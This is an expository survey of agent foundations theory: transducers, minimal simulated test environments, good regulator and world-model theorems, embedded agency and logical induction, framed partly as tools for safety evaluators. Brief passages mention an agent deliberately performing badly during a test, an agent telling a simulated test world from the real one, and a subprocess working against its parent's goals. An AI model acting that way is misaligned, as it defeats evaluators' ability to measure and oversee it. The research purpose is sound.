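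Many safety questions have only two answers, such as whether a user is lying. A belief about such a question is a point on a line segment, and an ordinary linear probe can find it. Shape matters only when there are at least three possible answers. Even with two, the theory could add a standard for how far the belief should move with each piece of evidence, so that researchers could tell when a model was too easily convinced or not convinced enough. Applying the standard requires the probability of each piece of evidence under each answer. Jerpelea could calculate those probabilities because he had planted the variable himself, but nobody knows them for an ordinary conversation.

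## Predicting a world that responds to actions

A transformer that predicts Mess3 has no influence on which symbol comes next, whereas an agent influences what it will observe because its actions change the world, or at least its view of the world. A language model also influences what it will observe once it runs commands on a computer and reads the results.

The theory of passive prediction does not cover a world that responds to actions. Suppose a robot has never gone through a certain door. An epsilon-machine built from its records could predict those records as well as possible and still contain no information about the room behind the door. In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) point out that statistics and machine learning usually assume that what is learned does not affect the learner's data. They extended computational mechanics to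 processes that respond to inputs.

### Transducers

A transducer is like an HMM that receives an input at every step. When it describes an agent's environment, the inputs are actions and the outputs are observations. It has one matrix, T⁽ʸ|ᵃ⁾, for each pair of action a and observation y. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the environment produces y and moves to state j, given that it is in state i and the agent takes action a. If only one action is possible, the transducer is an ordinary HMM.

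The definition of causal states changes in one respect. Two histories h and h′, each a record of both actions and observations, are equivalent when

P(future observations | future actions, h) = P(future observations | future actions, h′)

for every possible sequence of future actions. Without the future actions in this condition, the forecast would depend on what the agent was going to do. With them, it depends only on how the environment would respond. The resulting causal states and the transitions between them form the epsilon-transducer. Barnett and Crutchfield proved that the three theorems about causal states, on optimal prediction, minimal memory and uniqueness, also hold for it.

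Researchers in other fields developed much the same construction. In 2001, Littman and Sutton introduced "predictive state representations" in reinforcement learning. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning-theoretic side of agent foundations, described "instrumental states" in 2019.

When an environment responds to actions, the memory needed to predict it depends on who is acting in it. Barnett and Crutchfield give the example of a process that repeats each input one step late, so its causal state is the last input. Its statistical complexity is 1 bit if the inputs are fair coin tosses, but 0 if the input is always 1, because the process then stays in one state. To measure the complexity of the environment itself, they take the upper limit over all possible inputs.

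### A world with two rooms

Suppose a robot is in either the left or the right room, and its sensor reports the correct room with probability 0.9. The robot can stay, or it can try to move to the other room, which works with probability 0.8. The robot initially assigns each room probability 1/2. The sensor then reads "left", which raises its probability of being in the left room to 0.9.

The robot now tries to move. Before the next reading, the probability that it is in the left room is

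0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

and the probability that it is in the right room is 0.74. If the sensor now reads "right", Bayes' rule gives 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.026 for the left room and 0.74 × 0.9 = 0.666 for the right. After rescaling, the right room has a probability of 0.96.

If the robot had stayed and the sensor had read "right", both products would have been 0.09, and the rooms would have been equally likely. Starting from the same belief, the same reading therefore gives a probability of 0.96 or 0.5, depending on the action. In general, the update rule is the same as for an HMM, except that the matrix depends on the action as well as the observation.

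Adding a reward for each combination of state and action turns this world into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of decisions under incomplete information. An agent in a POMDP can act optimally on its belief, without keeping the full history. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits this result to a 1965 work by Åström. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) divides such an agent into a filter, which computes the belief, and a controller, which uses the belief to choose an action.

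In the two-room world, each belief gives different odds for the next reading, so every reachable belief is a separate causal state. Even if the robot never moves, the odds in favour of the left room are 9ⁿ to 1 once it has seen n more "left" readings than "right" ones, and n has no upper limit. The epsilon-transducer therefore has infinitely many states, although the world has only two.

An agent that makes perfect use of its history can still lack information that would improve its predictions. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) considers environments whose true state contains more information about the next observation than the entire history does. The two-room world is one of these environments, because anyone who could see the robot would predict its next reading better than the robot can.

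### How small a simulated world can be

Developers may want to test an agent in a simulation before letting it act in the real world, but accurate simulations take a lot of computing power. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, ask how far an evaluator can shrink a simulated world before the agent could tell it from the original. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat that receives all its sensations from a computer.

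They start from what they call the interface, which is the set of probabilities of every sequence of observations given every sequence of actions. If two simulations have the same interface, no agent can distinguish them, however intelligent, because in any experiment it could try, each outcome would have the same probability in both. The evaluator can therefore choose whichever is more convenient.

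One simulation that always works stores the complete history and looks up the odds for the next observation, but its memory grows forever. A better approach is to start from a detailed model and merge states that behave alike, a procedure called bisimulation. Two states can be merged if, for every action, they have the same chance of producing each observation and the same chance of leading to each group of merged states. For example, suppose the walls of the two-room world are either red or blue and the robot cannot see colour. The detailed model has four states, which merge into two.

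Merging states can stop before it reaches the smallest model. To check whether a smaller one might exist, Rosas and colleagues list, for each state, the probability of every observation sequence given every action sequence. If no state's list is a weighted sum of the others, no transducer with fewer states has the same interface. The two-room world passes this test, so two states are the minimum.

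Suppose a model has four states, A to D, and D's list equals A's plus B's minus C's. No two states behave alike, so none can be merged, but D is still redundant. Wherever the model would enter D with probability p, we can remove that transition, add p to the probabilities of entering A and B, and subtract p from the probability of entering C, without changing the probability of any sequence of observations. Rosas and colleagues show that any finite model with such a redundancy can be reduced this way, and they describe a practical algorithm for doing so. The reduced models can contain negative values, called quasi-probabilities, and they extend generalised HMMs to processes with inputs.

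These models have the fewest states, but they can assign a state a negative probability, such as −0.2, and states can't be sampled with negative probabilities. The simulation therefore has no definite sequence of hidden events that an evaluator could sample or inspect. For example, an evaluator could calculate the probability that the agent heard a fire alarm, but could not look up whether there had been a fire. Rosas and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

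The saving may also be smaller than the number of states suggests. An ordinary simulator only has to store its current state. A simulator that uses quasi-probabilities can still draw observations one at a time, because the probabilities of the observations are never negative, but it has to store and update a list of numbers to do so.

### What this offers an evaluator

The epsilon-transducer is the most useful model for interpretability. Rosas and colleagues prove that it is the smallest model whose state contains no information about the future beyond what the history provides. Any other such model reduces to it by merging states. The epsilon-transducer therefore contains everything an agent could learn about future observations through the interface. An evaluator who designed the test environment could calculate its epsilon-transducer and look for the same structure in the agent's activations,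 much as Shai and colleagues looked for the Mess3 fractal.

The calculation also shows what an agent cannot know. If a robot's behaviour in the two-room world varied with the colour of the walls, the robot would have to be getting information through a channel the evaluator had overlooked. But the epsilon-transducer can be a poor choice for running the test. In the two-room world it has infinitely many states, while a simulator that tracks the robot needs only two.

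Evaluators may also want to work backwards from a bad outcome. Suppose the robot was equally likely to start in either room, tried to move, and then read "right". That reading has a probability of 0.74 if the robot started on the left and 0.26 if it started on the right, so it probably started on the left. Rosas and colleagues suggest using such retrodictive beliefs to find the starting conditions from which an agent is likely to cause harm.

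The whole simulation of an HMM can always be run in reverse, but that of a transducer can be reversed only if, once the next state and the latest action are fixed, no other action affects the probabilities of the previous state. The two-room world meets this condition if the robot is equally likely to start in either room, but not if it always starts on the left.

*AI in a vat* is theoretical and reports no experiments on trained agents. Its main assumption is that the evaluator knows the interface exactly, which nobody does for an office or the internet. A compressed simulation leaves out everything that the larger one it came from left out, so an agent might be unable to tell the two apart and still easily tell both from the real office. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate versions to future work.

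They also require the simulation to work for every possible agent, which can make it larger than necessary. A simulation for an agent with known habits could sometimes be much smaller, as the constant-input example shows. But it might fail as soon as the agent did something unexpected, and finding unexpected behaviour is a large part of the purpose of a safety test.

### Splitting a world into modules

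Another way to make a simulation manageable is to divide it into parts. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) starts with the reverse operation, combining two transducers into one by feeding the outputs of the first into the second. The matrices of the combined transducer are tensor products of the original matrices, the same structure that allowed a transformer to hold separate beliefs about separate factors.

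Undoing the combination requires recognising when some of the variables form a module. The test measures how much information the past adds about a candidate module's future once its present hidden state and future inputs are known. If it adds none, the candidate is a transducer driven by the other variables. The algorithm finds the smallest group that passes, removes it, and repeats the search on the remaining variables. When several groups tie for smallest, different choices can lead to different decompositions.

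The main example is a solar-powered Mars rover. The camera images depend on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so position and camera form a navigation module. The battery and the internal temperature have to share a second module, because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature and the heater depends on the battery. The weather is a third module, which affects the rover but is not affected by its commands. If the only goal on a clear day is to reach a certain point, an evaluator can drop everything except navigation. At night, when the rover stands still and has to survive the cold, the evaluator can drop navigation.

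Boyd and colleagues also prove that combining the modules' epsilon-transducers gives the epsilon-transducer of the whole, so each can be worked out separately without loss. A researcher looking inside an agent that models the rover could then search for three small shapes instead of a single enormous one.

The paper reports no tests on trained networks, and its measures require probabilities over long histories, which are often intractable to compute. Its theorems also exclude feedback, meaning that observations may not influence later actions, which is a severe restriction for a theory about agents. For data without hidden variables, the paper has a second test, which checks whether past observations carry information about future actions beyond what past actions already provide. If they do, the test rejects the idea that the actions drive the observations. But if the robot in the two-room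 world moves whenever its sensor reads "left", its readings help to predict its later actions, and the test would reject an ordinary environment. Even the rover at night breaks the restriction, since its heating decisions depend on earlier voltage readings.

### Goals and the boundary of the agent

The agent can be a transducer too, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. Barnett and Crutchfield propose describing the loop as two transducers that feed each other. In an appendix, Boyd and colleagues show that the probability of any complete run is then a product of two factors, one for how the environment responds to the actions and one for how the agent responds to the observations.

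This describes what an agent does, but not what it is trying to achieve. Two robots in the two-room world could have identical filters and beliefs but different controllers, so that one heads for the left room and the other for the right. In a POMDP, the designer of the problem supplies a reward function, which determines which controller is best. In *AI in a vat*, the reward can be part of what the agent observes, so a simulation can reproduce it, but the theory does not explain why an agent would pursue it. Even a complete description of the agent's behaviour does not determine what it is trying to achieve, because many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

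The theory also requires the variables to be already divided into actions and observations. Barnett and Crutchfield suggest that, given a record of many variables, researchers could try every division into inputs and outputs and choose the best by a principle such as simplicity. That might identify a useful model, but the inputs in the simplest model need not be an agent's actions. A thermostat and the weather also exchange signals with their surroundings, and the definition of a transducer does not distinguish them from something that has goals.

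## Whether a capable agent must contain a model of the world

A transducer can describe everything an agent does without describing how the agent works. A thermostat and a caretaker may both keep a building warm, but only the caretaker could work out what to do if the boiler failed. Some kinds of success may require a world model, meaning information that predicts how the agent's environment will behave. If so, tests of an agent's behavior could show that it has a world model before anyone looks inside the agent.

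### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that controlling a system well requires a model of it. In their set-up, a random event S disturbs a system, and a regulator sees S and chooses an action R. S and R determine the outcome Z. A good regulator makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, so the outcome varies as little as the system allows.

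Alfred Harwood's *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example in which S has three equally likely values. For two of them, the regulator always produces the same outcome. For the third, it tosses a coin to choose between an action that leads to that outcome and one that leads to a different outcome. The usual outcome then has probability 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes the first action instead, the entropy falls to 0.

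Any regulator that randomises between actions with different outcomes can be improved in the same way, because moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy. A regulator may still randomise between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby dismiss this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds to each value of S with one fixed action. They call this regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states, and they conclude that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

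A fixed response is weak evidence of a model. If one action produces the same outcome whatever happens, a regulator that always takes it is optimal and simple, but its behaviour carries no information about the system. Low entropy in the outcome is also a poor measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would count as good. One reader of Harwood's explanation added that a real thermostat senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome, rather than the disturbance. On this view the theorem does not cover feedback controllers, although Harwood replied that one could chain copies of the set-up, one for each time step.

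*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers feedback, for deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. An observer decides which joint states of agent and environment are good, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good states that the combined system never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can accompany it in this set, and treats the list as what the agent believes to be possible. Virgo and colleagues prove that as the agent acts and senses, these lists change as a careful reasoner's beliefs would, except that the agent may forget some information.

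By this standard, even a doorstop has a model. It has only one internal state, so the observer attributes to it a single belief that never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects also has a model, but it changes with each clue. Virgo and colleagues accept this result and say that the model belongs partly to the observer. Their theorem is more general than the original, but an evaluator cannot use it to distinguish systems like the detective from systems like the doorstop.

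### What competence at many goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can pursue many different goals in the same environment.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. The environment's rules may involve chance but stay fixed over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions to choose from.

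The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals to complete in order, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. A goal can also consist of several alternative sequences, and completing any one of them achieves it. For instance, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

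The agent chooses each action deterministically from the goal and the history so far. If its failure rate is δ, then for every goal up to depth n its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. For example, where the best agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least 30 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how developers trained it.

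Richens and colleagues prove from these premises that one can estimate the probability of every transition in the environment from the agent's choices, with an error that shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals.

### Recovering one probability

Suppose the robot from the two-room world now has a perfect sensor. When it tries to move from the left room to the right, it succeeds with probability 0.8. An evaluator who does not know this number can recover it by giving the robot a goal with two alternatives:

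- Begin by trying to move, then succeed at most k times in ten attempts to leave the left room.
- Begin by staying put, then succeed more than k times in ten attempts to leave the left room.

The opening action only shows which alternative the robot has chosen and does not count towards the ten attempts. After each success the robot must return to the left room, which it can always do eventually. It has no influence over how many attempts succeed, so its only real decision is which alternative to pick.

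| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Choice of a perfect agent | Choice of an agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | more than 6 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | more than 7 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 8 | either |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | at most 9 | at most 9 |

A perfect agent switches at k = 8, so the evaluator estimates the probability as 8/10. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse alternative only if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. That is true at k = 8 but not at 7 or 9, so this agent switches at either 8 or 9, and the estimate is 0.8 or 0.9. The estimate from the perfect agent is exact partly by luck, because ten attempts can only give multiples of 0.1.

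In general, a goal with N attempts has a depth of 2N + 1, and the estimate p̂ of the true probability p satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

In this example, the bound is 0.13 for the perfect agent and 0.18 for the other. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, the evaluator needs 64 attempts with a perfect agent and 640 with an agent whose δ is 0.9. The evaluator can therefore estimate the probability accurately even from an agent that does far worse than the best possible one, provided the agent maintains its success rate over long enough goals.

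The bound is much less useful for rare events, which may be the ones a safety evaluator cares about most. Suppose an action causes an accident once in a thousand attempts. For goals with 100 attempts, a perfect agent will always choose the alternative with no accidents, so the evaluator will estimate the probability of an accident as 0. At least one accident becomes more likely than none only at 693 attempts or more.

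The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If such a robot's goal is to be in the right room at the next step and it tries to move, its choice shows that moving is at least as likely to succeed as staying. But the choice would be just as good whether both actions had a 0.01 or a 0.99 probability of success. Richens and colleagues prove that one-step choices can never narrow down any single transition probability. Choices about longer goals can, because the evaluator can ask how often the same event will happen.

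They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from random sequences of 500 to 10,000 steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. However, each agent had learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan. The experiment shows that an evaluator can extract a model from behaviour, but not that an agent designed without a model would acquire one.

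Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path to general agents". This conclusion depends on whether generality includes goals like the ones above. Choosing between "at most 7" and "more than 7" amounts to answering a question about a probability, and an agent that answers all such questions correctly must have the information needed to answer them. The premise is less demanding than it looks, because the proof needs only a small set of these goals, not every goal of a given depth. But a real agent could be very useful without ever facing such a choice, and the theorem would then imply nothing about it.

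### Other changes to the premises

In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that face new environments instead of new goals. They showed that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which others. An agent needs less causal knowledge to be competent at many goals. For example, if two variables change together at each step, it can plan perfectly from the transition probabilities without knowing which one influences the other.

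*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent never acts at random. If an agent tosses a coin between the two alternatives, its choices carry no information about which is more likely, yet it succeeds at least half as often as the best agent. The theorem therefore requires δ to be below 1/2. In one example, an agent with δ = 0.2 has 20 attempts at an event with probability 0.35. The evaluator looks for the largest k at which the agent is at least as likely to choose "more than k" as "at most k". This can be 5, 6 or 7, which gives estimates of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The general bound is looser and guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.23.

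Cifuentes also proves the result for agents that cannot see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same to them. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will complete its attempts as surely as one that navigates well, and only the opening choice requires knowledge. But the goals refer to the true states, and an agent that had only ever received identical observations could not have learned how those states change. It could meet the premise only by luck or if somebody had built the knowledge in. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. This version of the theorem is therefore less relevant to real agents than it first appears.

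A third result greatly reduces the range of goals the agent has to master. With ten attempts, "at most k" and "more than k" together cover all 1,024 sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes shows that a choice between just two sequences is enough, one a run of successes and the other a run of failures. In the two-room world, seven successes in a row have a probability of 0.21, a single failure has 0.20, and eight successes in a row have 0.17. A perfect agent therefore prefers seven successes to one failure, and one failure to eight successes. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of success is between 0.797 and 0.812. The method also works for imperfect agents if they do not act at random and δ is below 1/2.

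### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure

The world-model theorems concern information, which a system can contain without doing anything like planning. The agent structure problem is the further question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Agent-like behaviour means steering many different environments towards a narrow range of states. Scott Garrabrant raised the question in 2019, and John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) made it better known. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) proposes that an agent's structure has three parts. A world model learns from observations, a planning module uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of the agent's values determines which result is best.

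The standard test case is a giant lookup table, which lists every possible sequence of observations and an action for each. It could copy any agent's behaviour exactly, although it has no planning module and no separate representation of values. But if an agent receives one of ten possible observations at each step, the table needs 10²⁰ rows for the twentieth step alone.

A table that also had entries for every goal would satisfy the premises of Richens and colleagues' theorem. An evaluator could query it in the same way and recover the same transition probabilities, because the procedure uses only the agent's choices. The table therefore contains a world model in their sense but lacks agent structure, so their theorem cannot settle the agent structure problem.

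*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests two ways to exclude the table. One is to limit the length of the program, which forces it to compress the table, perhaps into something like a model and a planner. The other is to require success in a wider range of environments, since any finite table will eventually lack a row for some situation. The environments have to be varied, because simple rules can solve simple tasks. In mazes without loops, for example, an agent can always reach the end by following the left wall.

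Researchers hope to find a formula that gives the minimum amount of agent structure a program must have, based on its length, running time and performance. This is not yet a precise conjecture, because nobody has defined "amount of agent structure". *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* is more modest. It models policies as finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states) and infers something about their structure from robust behaviour alone.

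Alex Flint, commenting on Wentworth's post, described an agent that plans without storing a world model. It starts with a rough plan and samples many possible models of the world. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one in proportion to its score, discards the models, and repeats. Flint argued that the plan should end up the same as if the agent had first worked out its beliefs and then planned. Someone reading the agent's memory would find no record of its overall beliefs. The method generally takes more computation, so Flint suggested that the most efficient agents might still keep modelling and planning separate.

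*Agent structure problem*, by the research group Dovetail, argues that finding out whether behaviour implies structure would help with safety either way. If it does, a system's performance in training would set a minimum on how agentic it is. If it doesn't, developers might be able to build reliable, capable systems that are not agents and are therefore less dangerous. Without further conditions, it seems doubtful that such systems would be less dangerous, because a table of a dangerous agent's responses would do the same harm as the agent in every situation it covered. The two would differ in new situations, where the agent might find another route to its goal but the table would have no entry.

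### From behaviour to activations

Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the activations determine what the agent does. This is true only of the activations across many goals taken together. To choose between "at most 7" and "more than 7", the robot only needs to know which is more likely. An evaluator gets the figure of 0.8 by combining the robot's choices for several values of k, and that figure need not appear in the activations during any single run. The network could have learned a separate rule for each goal, like a lookup table.

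A researcher whose probe finds no world model therefore cannot conclude that the agent lacks the information. An evaluator who recovers a model from behaviour does not learn which activations to examine or change. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan. The steering experiments on belief states do address whether those states are used, at least for predictions.

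Behavioural recovery works even when a developer keeps the network's weights private, and the same procedure applies to any agent that meets the premises. But it can miss knowledge that the agent fails to act on. An agent might understand its environment but plan badly, or deliberately make poor choices during a test. In both cases, a probe might find knowledge that doesn't show in the agent's behaviour.

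The probes in the belief-state experiments found an estimate of the current hidden state, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the rules by which states change. Their main theorem is about the true rules, which may differ from what the agent believes. To recover the agent's own model, an evaluator has to assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. The same procedure then returns the probabilities the agent acts on, including any that are wrong.

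In a large environment, the main obstacle is that the evaluator has to list the states before asking about them. The test environment already had 2,000 transition probabilities, and each required its own series of questions. In a realistic environment, even a partial list of states would reflect how the evaluator divides up the world, which may not be how the agent does. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to search for the agent's own categories, but may not find them.

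## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

The theorems about world models treat an agent and its environment as two separate systems that exchange actions and observations. The agent can be any size, and nothing in the environment can change how the agent works. But a robot, or a language model running on a server, is a physical part of its world and much smaller than that world. Agent foundations researchers call such a system an embedded agent. Much of their work is about how far the standard theory of rational choice still applies to embedded agents.

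### The ideal agent outside its world

In the standard theory, an agent lists the ways the world could be, gives each a probability, and takes the action with the highest average utility. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes this idea to its limit. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives each program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. At step k it chooses the action

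aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each max ranges over the actions available at one step, and the Σ after it ranges over the observations and rewards that could follow. The bracket is the total reward up to the final step m. The last sum covers every program that would produce that whole sequence of observations and rewards in response to those actions.

Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, one 100 bits long and the other 103. The shorter one has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. If going left earns a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, its expected reward is about 0.89. If going right earns 0 under the shorter program and 5 under the longer one, its expected reward is about 0.56, so AIXI goes left.

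If some program of length ℓ predicts the observations well, AIXI's total prediction loss exceeds that program's by at most ℓ bits, however long the run and whatever the world is like. But the guarantees about AIXI's actions require the true environment to be among the programs it considers, an assumption called realizability.

An embedded agent cannot meet that assumption in this way. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and never has to think about themselves. AIXI is uncomputable because it has to weigh every possible program, but the environments it considers are all computable, so none of them contains AIXI or another agent like it. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI is an ideal for a different problem, not that it is too slow to run, since an ideal can be useful without running.

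### Taking five dollars instead of ten

An agent that cares only about money has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. This is trivial for an agent outside the world. An embedded agent may know its own source code and so be able to work out what it will choose. If it is certain that it won't take the five, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the five is 0/0, so it can't calculate the expected utility of taking the five in the usual way.

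Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that relies on proofs can do worse than break down. In their example, a program U pays 10 if the agent A takes the ten and 5 if it takes the five. The agent knows both programs and spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A takes the five, U pays x, and if A takes the ten, U pays y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The problem with this rule comes from the statement P: "if A takes the five, U pays 5, and if A takes the ten, U pays 0."

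1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
2. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because A does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the two programs, so the agent's own logic can prove it.
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof.
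5. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent takes the five because it can prove that taking the ten would pay nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the five. The proof is valid, so the agent has no logical mistake to find by thinking for longer.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example depends partly on the agent's rule, under which the ten is the default and only a proof can lead to the five. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs first, then took whichever bill came out better, would take the ten. But misleading proofs can be short too, and they stay short if one replaces U with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse.

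Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own action avoids dividing by zero but doesn't make its expectations sensible. An agent might believe that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so always go left. Another remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. This works in many cases, but a rare random act can have different consequences from a habit. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance of theft but would never hire a habitual thief, so the agent's occasional thefts would make stealing look more profitable than it would be as a habit.

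Few real systems make decisions by searching for proofs, and Demski and Garrabrant do not expect advanced AI to fail in this way. They use the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory definition of what would happen if a system that can predict its own action took a different one.

### Putting the agent's actions into its model

An obvious way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Researchers usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI and test it in a very simple environment where each observation is a copy of the action just taken.

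Ordinary AIXI learns this environment whatever actions it takes. But for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will be a copy, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct observations falls to zero. The sequence has to be uncomputable, but AIXI's own actions come from an uncomputable calculation, so its model cannot rule out such a sequence.

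The failure depends on the technicality that some programs stop producing output, which means the probabilities joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. Rescaling them to add up to one fixes the problem for every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the fix extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequence itself, so Wyeth and Hutter have proved that the obvious approach loses a guarantee, but not that the agent would behave badly.

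### Four problem areas

Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulties of embedded agency into four areas.

*Decision theory* studies how to choose when the world is not a function of the agent's action. This includes the five-and-ten problem and cases in which others can predict the agent. Suppose Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. After drawing a low card, she does best to show it and lose nothing. But if she always does this, hiding a card reveals that it is high and costs her a dollar, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, she loses 25 cents every time. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have seemed best before the draw. This requires an earlier self that could foresee every situation, which a small agent doesn't have.

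*Embedded world-models* concerns an agent that cannot hold a complete description of its own world, let alone of every possible world. *Robust delegation* is the problem of building a more intelligent successor that keeps to the original goals and, perhaps, accepts correction. An embedded agent's future self is such a successor. *Subsystem alignment* is about keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might set up a process to make money, and that process might make more money by wrecking the world.

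The strongest theorems so far are about the first three areas.

### Logical induction

An agent smaller than its world cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows, so it has to be uncertain about logical facts as well as empirical ones. Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is then a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of the sum, without calculating anything.

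*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the laws of probability with a condition on a betting market. Each logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share and has to buy or sell at that price. The price is the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences as trading goes on.

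A trader is a program that produces a rule each day for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. It must produce the rule for day n in time polynomial in n, and the numbers of shares must vary continuously with the prices. A world assigns true or false to each sentence in a way that is consistent with what the prover has shown so far, and the trader's holdings have a value in each world. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

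Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover reaches the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit. Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved. If "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, a trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5 for shares worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

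A classic argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. The condition is a weaker form of the requirement to avoid such bets. To avoid all of them, a reasoner would have to know every consequence of its beliefs, whereas a logical inductor only has to be safe from bettors whose strategies can be computed efficiently.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the condition:

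1. List every efficient trader, by pairing each program with each polynomial time limit. On day n, only the first n traders on the list are active.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each copy's trades so that it can never lose more than its budget in any remaining world.
3. Combine all the copies into one trading firm, in which trader k's copy with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the copies' combined losses can never exceed $2. If any trader exploited the market, the firm would therefore exploit it too, because one copy's gains would grow without limit while the others lost at most $2.
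4. Choose the prices for day n so that the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars from that day's trades in any world. Its total gain then stays below $1, so the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader.

In step 4, the prices and the trades depend on each other, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. The proof uses an adjustment that raises the price of every share the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of every share it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the firm's demands vary continuously with the prices, this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. For example, if the firm wants 0.7 − p shares at price p, the fixed point is $0.70, where it wants none. At a fixed point, the firm can only buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither can make a profit. The algorithm then searches for prices close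 enough to a fixed point.

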